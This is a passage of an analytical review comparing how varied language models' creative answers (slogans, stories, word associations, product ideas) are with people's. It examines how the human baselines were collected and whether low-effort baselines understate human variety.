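| Alternative uses | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Stories | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.72 |

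With plain instructions, all nine ratios and their full 95% confidence intervals were below 1. GPT-5.4 had the lowest ratio for slogans (0.179 before rounding) and stories, but Claude had the lowest for alternative uses, so no model was the most repetitive on every task. Adding the profiles raised eight of the nine ratios, and Claude's slogans then did not differ significantly in variety from people's.

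Azad and Baten tested the models at three temperatures and with 32 profiles, but all 95 slogan writers answered under the same conditions, so the human figure in each ratio did not change.

### Eight comparisons side by side

Other studies have made similar comparisons with different people and tasks. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave people and models the alternative uses task and two word tests. In one test, participants wrote a chain of words, each prompted by the last, and in the other they listed ten words as unrelated as possible. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) took its human stories from Reddit. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compared what students and models associate with five American cities.

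The first table below describes the human side of eight comparisons, and the second describes the model side.

| Study | People | Pay | Time | Request | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azad and Baten, slogans | 95 on Prolific | Local minimum wage | 3 minutes | "as many creative marketing slogans as you can" | At least 3, average 7 |
| Azad and Baten, uses | 109, from an earlier dataset | Not reported | Not reported | Uses other than the normal one; exact wording not reported | Up to 6 per object |
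| Azad and Baten, stories | 87 Reddit writers | None | No limit | Three Reddit prompts | 1 |
| Wenger and Kenett | 102 on Prolific | $15 an hour | 19 minutes on average for the survey | Creative uses, word chains, unrelated words | Many uses, up to 20 linked words, 10 unrelated words |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 of the researchers | Not reported | Not reported | 100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" | 1 per prompt |
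| Murthy and colleagues | Participants in an earlier color experiment | Not reported | Not reported | Click the color most associated with a word | 2 per word |
| Thennal D K and Hatzel | Reddit writers | None | No limit | 44 Reddit prompts | Two stories per prompt in total |
| Terwiesch and colleagues | 50 MBA students in 2021 | None reported (coursework) | Not reported | A product for college students under $50 | Several; 200 ideas drawn from the pool |
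| France and Albinsson | 173 students, on paper | Not reported | Not reported | "impressions, words, images, associations, or feelings" | Up to 4 per city |
| Lu and colleagues | 176 on Prolific | About £6.40 an hour | Not reported | Activities to pass the time with the objects in a room | At least 3 |

| Study | Models | Request | Temperature, personas and other changes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
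| Azad and Baten, May 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | One answer per conversation | Temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3; 32 personality profiles | 50 per task in the main test |
| Wenger and Kenett, 2025 | 22, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | The same three tests | An extra instruction encouraging creativity | Each model treated as one respondent |
| Zhang and colleagues, April 2025 | 20, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same prompts | Temperature 1.0; four ways of asking | 10 per prompt |
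| Murthy and colleagues, 2025 | 10 small open models | Type a six-digit color code | Temperatures up to 2.0; personas; irrelevant or scrambled text | 150 simulated people, 2 answers per word |
| Thennal D K and Hatzel, June 2026 | 10, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same Reddit prompts | Temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 for some models; earlier stories left in view | 2 per prompt |
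| Terwiesch and colleagues, July 2026 | 9, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini Pro 2.0 | The students' request, with a word range | Temperatures from 0 to 1; personas, design constraints, sonnets | Usually 100, drawn from 2,000 |
| France and Albinsson, July 2026 | 6, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | "descriptive adjectives or short phrases" | Temperatures from 1.0 to 1.8; five prompts, all with a student persona | About 173 per setting |
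| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | The same task | Temperature 1.0; with or without a participant's profile | 568 and 575 activities |

Researchers reported the rate of pay for only three of the ten human samples, and a time limit for the whole task only for the slogan writers. They usually describe the models' settings much more precisely.

Some studies also gave people and models different requests. Murthy and colleagues' participants chose from 88 colors, while the models answered with six-digit codes, which can specify more than 16 million. France and Albinsson asked students for words, images or feelings, but asked the models for adjectives or short phrases. Some of the difference between human and model answers could therefore come from the requests.

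### Several conditions for models, usually one for people

Every team in the tables varied the models' prompt or settings. Only Lu and colleagues also gave people different versions of the task to compare the results. Some participants saw 32 objects and others 25, and the list included either another person or a mannequin. These changes affected what people could write about, but not their pay, time or goal. France and Albinsson also varied their booklet, but only in details of presentation, such as the order of the cities and tasks and the positions of the male and female speakers in a picture.

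Varying the setup for models but not for people shows how far a model's score can move, but it makes the human figure look more fixed than it may be. The difference has two reasonable justifications. People bring their own memories and tastes to a question, while every new conversation with a model starts from the same place, so a persona partly makes up for what the model lacks. Developers also want to know which settings make a model less repetitive.

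Giving a model personas doesn't always bring its answers close to people's. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's values and thinking style, only 5% of its activities involved relaxation or housework, compared with 3% without the profiles and 32% for people. Terwiesch and colleagues found that student personas made GPT-4o's product ideas about 98% as varied as the students'. Stranger personas, such as Mars colonists and time travelers, led to less varied ideas than the student personas.

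How researchers collect a model's answers can affect their variety more than temperature does. GPT-4o's product ideas had about 88% of the variety of the students' ideas when it wrote them in long lists, but 58% when it wrote each one in a separate conversation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the figure for lists only from 88% to 80%. Azad and Baten used separate conversations, in which a model has no access to its earlier answers and so can't avoid repeating them. This may explain part of the gap between their low scores and the higher ones of Terwiesch and colleagues.

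*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (July 2026) compares metaphors by simulated writers with metaphors people wrote under three conditions, including one in which AI helped them find ideas. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set. The least varied human set came from the people who had AI help, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6's best result was less varied than that. Raising the temperature increased the models' variety, but the gains leveled off before the models matched that human set.

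This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a single baseline, because switching to another of the three human conditions would not reverse the result. However, a short deadline or a low fee might narrow people's answers more or less than AI help does.

### Where models matched or exceeded people

France and Albinsson found the clearest case of a model exceeding human variety. They ran 150 combinations of model, temperature and prompt, and plotted 12 of them against the students' answers. One measure was normalized entropy, which is how evenly a group's answers are spread over the words it uses. On the word-association task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than the students when run at a temperature of 1.8 with a prompt asking it to sample from the full range of possible responses. The students scored highest on the other two tasks, which were to complete a sentence about a good or bad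 trip.

A second measure used the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same. The students scored only about average on this measure in all three tasks, so some model settings produced more varied words than they did.

France and Albinsson conclude that unusual compound adjectives, and not a wider range of topics, seem to explain Gemini's variety. The list of its most typical terms includes "walletemptying" and "walletdraining", which count as two different words although they make the same complaint about prices. Asking the models for adjectives may have encouraged such compounds. The comparison may also have favoured the students on the sentence tasks, because they wrote less than most of the models and shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words. The result shows that a model can match people's variety of words, but it is weak evidence that the model had as many different ideas.

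Terwiesch and colleagues came close to human variety by combining 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The mixture had 99% of the students' variety, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo alone reached 98%, so their statement that no single model came close seems too strong. OpenAI's o3-mini was lowest, at 64%, and repeatedly proposed desk organizers. All of these models date from 2023 to early 2025.

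They also checked whether their measure was picking up writing style. Students used rhetorical questions, exclamations and personal anecdotes, while the original GPT-4 wrote like a product catalog. After another model rewrote all the ideas in one style, 80% of the gap between the students and GPT-4 remained, or 90% when GPT-4 had seen examples, so most of the gap came from the products themselves.

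Wenger and Kenett are less optimistic about mixing models. They treated each model as one member of a group and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even when they compared only one model from each family. Individually, the models were at least as original as people. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers differ slightly more from one another, but people's answers still varied more. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and the models in Terwiesch and colleagues' study wrote long lists, so mixing models may help with some requests and not others.

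When three leading models were given their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time, their answers were about as varied as those of Zhang and colleagues' eight researchers. Thennal D K and Hatzel ran a stricter test with stories, in which each model was also given stories by other models. The models' stories became somewhat less alike, but they still resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. It may be harder to avoid repeating a plot than to avoid repeating a car or capital city.

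Small models can also give varied answers that aren't very useful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests from April 2025, ten answers from Llama 3.2 1B fell into 7.7 distinct groups on average, compared with 2.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a 10-point score that also counted quality, Llama was only slightly higher, at 2.8 to Claude's 2.4.

Training a model to act as an assistant may be one cause of repetition. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (September 2026) argues that models without this training capture the variety of human speakers much better. Their replies in Reddit conversations were substantially more varied than those of assistant models. This supports the explanation, although the replies may still be less varied than people's.

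The newest models named in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all available by July 2026. Companies have since released more capable models, and these scores may not apply to them.

### Volunteers on Reddit and paid participants

Reddit writers can skip prompts that give them no ideas, while paid participants have to write something whatever the topic. Reddit writers also have no deadline and write for readers who can vote on their work. Fewer of their stories should therefore be written just to finish a task. But they are hobbyists who may share favorite genres and plot twists, and researchers usually know little else about them.

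A bigger problem is that Reddit writers can read earlier replies before they start. They may avoid an obvious ending that is already taken, which would make the stories more varied than independent ones, or imitate a joke that got many votes, which would make them less varied. Azad and Baten do not describe any step to deal with this.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tried to limit the problem by using only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. This left the second writer little time to read the first story and then write one of 200 to 300 words. Both writers could still have read a third story that someone else had posted earlier. Thennal D K and Hatzel also required at least 100 upvotes, and it is unclear whether votes favor unusual stories or familiar ones. Some of the stories may date from as late as 2024, so their writers could have used a chatbot.

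Their main result was clear despite these problems. They took one story as a reference and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative, using human judges for 100 cases and automated methods for the rest. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference, it should be chosen often if that source's stories tend to be alike. In the largest automated comparison, the story from the same source was chosen about 74% to 90% of the time for the larger models, but only 31% of the time for people.

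The human figure is below half because a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This would happen if people's stories varied widely and the models' stories were near the middle of that range, since a story in the middle is closer to most people's stories than those stories are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret the leading models' stories this way, as generic versions of what people write.

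Paid participants usually can't see one another's answers, which makes their answers more independent. The main risk is that they use a chatbot. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a critique from September 2026, describes a small pilot in which crowdsourced participants answered three prompts. The researchers suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they didn't use the pilot as a baseline.

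*Artificial Hivemind* did not measure how varied people's answers to its prompts are, so it lacks a human baseline for judging how repetitive models are. Models that keep comparing time to a river may be unusually repetitive, or they may be repeating a metaphor that people also favor. Even identical answers are weak evidence of unusual repetitiveness if the question invites them, since people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often say "bee" too.

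The risk of machine-written answers seems to depend heavily on the platform. Terwiesch and colleagues cite audits suggesting that AI writes about 4% of responses on Prolific, and possibly less than 1%. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 Prolific participants for finishing in under five minutes or failing attention checks. They also repeated part of their analysis with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. Terwiesch and colleagues' students also wrote their ideas before then, in 2021. Old answers avoid the risk, but if they are public, they may be in the models' training data. France and Albinsson used paper booklets, which made pasting impossible.

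In most comparisons, models' answers were less varied than people's, even though the groups of people were very different. Terwiesch and colleagues applied one measure of similarity to data from three earlier studies. Their figures imply a ratio of 0.98 for GPT-3 against 42 Dutch students, 0.82 for GPT-4 against 151 Prolific participants, and 0.72 for one way of using GPT-4 against entrants in a contest for business ideas. The tasks and models differed too, so these figures can't show which group of people was the most varied. That would require giving the same prompt to volunteers and paid participants, which none of the eight teams did.

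## Do low-effort baselines understate human variety? The argument step by step

Most of the people whose answers serve as a yardstick for language models answered under a single set of conditions. For some of them, that meant a short task and modest pay. The argument that such baselines understate human variety has four steps:

1. Many human baselines come from short, modestly paid tasks.
2. People's answers are more alike under those conditions than they would be with more time, a better reward or a request for originality.
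3. Language models answer without these limits, because they don't get tired or bored and don't work for a fee.
4. The baselines therefore understate how varied people's answers would be under matched conditions.

Domanti and colleagues make a related argument about originality rather than spread. They suggest that weak motivation and time pressure may have held some students back. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* argues that nobody can call models repetitive without comparing them with humans answering the same prompts. It doesn't predict whether that comparison would make models look better or worse.

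If low-effort baselines do understate human variety, that strengthens most of the published findings. It casts doubt only on those in which a model's answers were at least as varied as people's, such as the slogans Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when given personality profiles.

### How many baselines are quick and cheap

The obvious objection to the first step is that many baselines don't fit the description. Azad and Baten and seven other teams used ten human samples between them. Three came from Prolific, two from Reddit volunteers, two from students and one from the researchers themselves. The recruitment and pay for the other two are unclear.

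But people can also answer quickly when they aren't paid. Parikh's human baseline comes from American undergraduates who, in about 2004, listed as many members of each category as they could. Parikh used only the first word each student gave, which probably took a few seconds. Parikh expects a broader sample to give more varied answers because students are a narrow group, not because they were in a hurry.

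The country category shows how much a first answer can depend on who is asked. In it, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers. The students' answers were far more concentrated than the models'. With more time, some students might have named a country other than their own, but students from a dozen countries would have given more varied answers even in a hurry.

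The audit in *HumanVQA* found that reports seldom state a time limit, so readers often can't tell how much effort a baseline represents. The first step of the argument is therefore true of some baselines, false of others and impossible to check for many.

### Whether more effort makes answers differ

The second step is the weakest, because most of the evidence for it concerns the originality of individual answers rather than the variety among them. Longer time limits and instructions to be creative make answers more original, while a higher flat fee seems to do little. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people's ideas received an average originality rating of 2.57 when they started from users' needs and 2.93 when they had to borrow from a different field. The higher rating doesn't show that the ideas were more varied, because the ratings would have been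 just as high if everyone had borrowed the same thing.

Low effort could also make a baseline look more varied, for two reasons. First, careless text adds apparent variety, although researchers can deal with this by removing invalid answers. Second, people who think carefully may share an idea of what a good answer looks like and so give more similar answers, which is harder to correct for.

Suppose hurried people are equally likely to choose any of 20 themes for a smartphone slogan, including jokes about the battery. The chance that two of them choose the same theme is 1 in 20. Given an hour and a prize, they might all reject 15 of the themes as unsuitable for an advertisement. If they are equally likely to choose any of the other five, the chance of a match rises to 1 in 5. The extra effort may improve each slogan while making the set less varied.

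There is a hint from language models that deliberation can have this effect. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Parikh tested 25 that let users turn this off. With reasoning on, 22 of them gave more conventional answers. On average, their answers were about one and a half times as common among other models' answers as they were with reasoning off. This shows that thinking for longer does not always lead away from the obvious answer, but the test measured agreement with other models, not spread, and people may behave differently.

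The best reply comes from the few experiments that compared answers directly. Students agreed much less often when they named the least similar member of a category than when they gave an example, and people's last word associations were more varied than their first. Both results concern single words, and neither experiment varied pay or compared time limits. The results make it likely that people's answers vary more when they try to avoid the obvious and have many alternatives, but they don't show that people trying to write a good slogan would produce a more varied set with more time.

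### What matched conditions would mean for a model

Boredom may not affect models, but researchers often give them very plain requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* describes a test in which 15 models wrote metaphors about 12 topics. When the request was just "Write a metaphor about time", 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

The researchers then tried five other wordings, chosen in advance. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and do something else. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. All five also increased variety on most of the embedding measures. However, the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0,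 and the increase was not statistically significant.

Parikh found a similar pattern with fruit. When asked to name a fruit, 44 models gave only four different answers. When asked for an unusual fruit, they gave twelve, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A plain request therefore elicits less variety than models can produce, just as hurried people may give less varied answers than they could. If both are true, the two underestimates partly cancel out when a researcher takes the ratio of human to model variety.

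It is also unclear what matching the conditions would mean, since a model has no use for a higher wage. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses this problem for image recognition. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons "species-fair", so that superficial limits on performance aren't mistaken for differences in competence, and recommends such comparisons.

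One approach is to give the machine human limits. In one study, researchers passed images through a model of the human retina before a program classified them. A second approach is to give people the machine's limits. Image classifiers had labeled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seemed bizarre because people see no object in them. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to do the same, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. A third approach is to give each side a different task that suits it. For example, psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults.

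For slogans, these approaches lead to different experiments. One researcher could turn off a model's reasoning and limit it to one quick attempt. Another could ask each person for just one slogan, as Azad and Baten asked the models. A third could offer people an hour and a prize, and give the model whatever instructions produce its most varied slogans. All three are reasonable ways to match conditions, but they could produce different estimates of human variety. The fourth step is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which one they mean.

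### How far the scores could move

For one baseline, it is possible to calculate how much the argument matters. Crowding among the human slogans was 0.596 in Azad and Baten's data. If those slogans had been more or less varied and the models' had stayed the same, each ratio would have been

new ratio = published ratio × (1 − 0.596) / (1 − new human crowding)

This calculation uses only Azad and Baten's published figures, though they do not make it themselves. The table gives the results for several levels of human crowding. If the argument is right, better conditions would move human crowding towards the left of the table.

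| Model's slogans | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.596 (published) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plain request | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4, personality profiles | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, personality profiles | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

GPT-5.4's score with a plain request hardly changes. Its published 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.28, so sampling uncertainty alone is larger than any change in that row.

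The baseline matters much more for Claude with personality profiles. Claude's slogans would have been about 14% less varied than people's if human crowding had been 0.55, but more varied than people's if it had been just above 0.61. A small change in how the 95 people worked could therefore affect whether Claude appears to match them.

No experiment shows how much giving people an hour or a prize would change human crowding, so 0.55 is only an illustration. Even if crowding fell to about 0.5, the practical minimum for a large set, a slogan score would be only about a fifth lower. For stories, where human crowding was about 0.69, the score could in principle fall by more than a third. But those stories came from Reddit volunteers with no deadline, so the low-effort argument applies least to them.

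Giving both people and models better conditions could even raise a model's score. If those conditions multiply the model's variety by *a* and people's variety by *b*, the ratio of model variety to human variety is multiplied by *a*/*b*. For slogans, *b* can't be much more than 1.24. Personality profiles alone multiplied Claude's variety by 1.43 and GPT-5.4's by about 5. Based on these figures, a plain request may have limited the models' variety more than working for three minutes at minimum wage limited people's.

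Giving a model a different profile each time is arguably not equivalent to getting more effort from people, because the profiles themselves supply some of the variety, whereas paying people more supplies none. A better test would give people and models the same additional instruction, such as to avoid the slogan that most others would write.

### The opposite argument

Human baselines could also be too varied. Azad and Baten's 95 participants ranged from teenagers or young adults to people over 65, and from high school graduates to people with doctorates. A single person would probably write a less varied set of slogans than a group this mixed, so comparing one model with the whole group may make the model look too repetitive.

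*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) supports part of this argument. It recommends that a model imitating a particular person be consistent, as that person would be, and that the variety of a population come from combining many simulated people, "rather than emerging from a single, self-inconsistent set of samples." If so, we should not expect fifty plain requests to one model to show a population's variety.

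*CogGym* (2026) compared human and machine responses in many experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses over ten runs were much less varied than people's. The researchers also asked the model to predict the full range of human responses, and in the vast majority of experiments this prediction was closer to the real distribution than the ten runs were. In Firestone's terms, the model's performance in repeated runs understated its competence, because it could describe more variety than it produced.

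However, the opposite argument, that one model is being compared with many people, cannot explain all of the difference. If it could, a group of different models should be about as varied as a group of people. Parikh tested this by giving each model a single vote, its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer took an average of 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

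*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that using more models adds very little variety. Sixteen models responding to short scenarios with no single correct answer produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct responses, compared with 1.43 for sixteen responses from one model. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the responses from one model came from versions of the task that listed the options in different orders, which probably added variety.

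Many of Parikh's 105 models are successive versions from the same company, so the panel is not a random sample of independent respondents. That could explain some of the agreement, but it would not make the panel a better source of variety for users, who have to choose among the same models.

Some findings involve no human answers, so neither argument applies to them and hurried participants can't have caused them. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the alternative uses task, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a set of everyday open-ended prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

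But the trend may partly reflect style. Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so models that began formatting their lists the same way would seem to have more similar ideas. Parikh's one-word answers avoid this problem, and they showed no general trend across releases once small and large models were separated. Even if models are becoming more alike, comparing them only with each other can't show whether they are more alike than people.

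### Ordinary behavior or the best people can do

The arguments about effort and pooling both work only if there is a correct level of human variety for a baseline to capture. That level depends on what the comparison is for. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* describes the common worry as a claim about displacement, in which models replace human writing with something less varied. To test that claim, researchers need to know how varied the replaced writing was, including any clichés.

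Some ordinary writing takes a lot of effort, though. Three minutes may be more than most people spend on a caption for a holiday photograph, but an advertising agency may work on a slogan for weeks. Even if a researcher is interested only in normal behavior, quick answers are a suitable baseline for the caption but not for the slogan. The low-effort argument is therefore strongest when a model replaces work that people would have done carefully.

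The baseline also depends on whose ordinary behavior the researcher measures. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models scored about as well as a representative sample of American adults on a test of creative word association, while professional actors differed from every other group. The test did not measure spread, but the same model could look ordinary or limited depending on whether the baseline came from the public or from professionals. Domanti and colleagues doubt that it makes much sense to speak of humanity's average creativity.

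A hurried baseline is a more serious problem for researchers who want to know what people are capable of. Firestone gives the example of infants who drop their toys, apparently without expecting them to fall. When psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float without support, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. They had some understanding of gravity but too little control of their hands to show it. If people wrote much more varied slogans when given an hour and a prize, the three-minute limit would have hidden an ability in a similar way.

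Removing a limit can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Likewise, if people given an hour wrote slogans that were just as similar, haste would no longer be a good explanation for the similarity.

The idea of competence is harder to apply to a group's variety than to one person's knowledge. If a researcher gave each of 95 people a different feature of the phone to advertise, their slogans would almost certainly become more varied. But much of that variety would come from the researcher's list, as it does when a model receives a different personality profile each time. There is no obvious maximum for the variety people can produce on their own, so a study of human capability has to state how much help it allows.

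The human standard can also be set too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's 2013 term for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Comparing a model's first slogan with the most varied work that well-paid people could produce under ideal conditions may be an example of this mistake, because the model's users would rarely have worked under such conditions.

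Existing standards help readers judge these choices, but researchers designed many of them for tests of ability. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) proposed a framework for rigorously evaluating human performance in comparisons with machine learning systems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. A report without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* adds two requirements that matter for variety. Researchers should compare similar numbers of answers from people and models, and compare the whole distribution of answers, not only the average.

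It makes sense to ask for people's best performance on a test of ability because some results are usually better than others. More variety is not better or worse in itself, so asking for people's best would not suit every comparison of variety.
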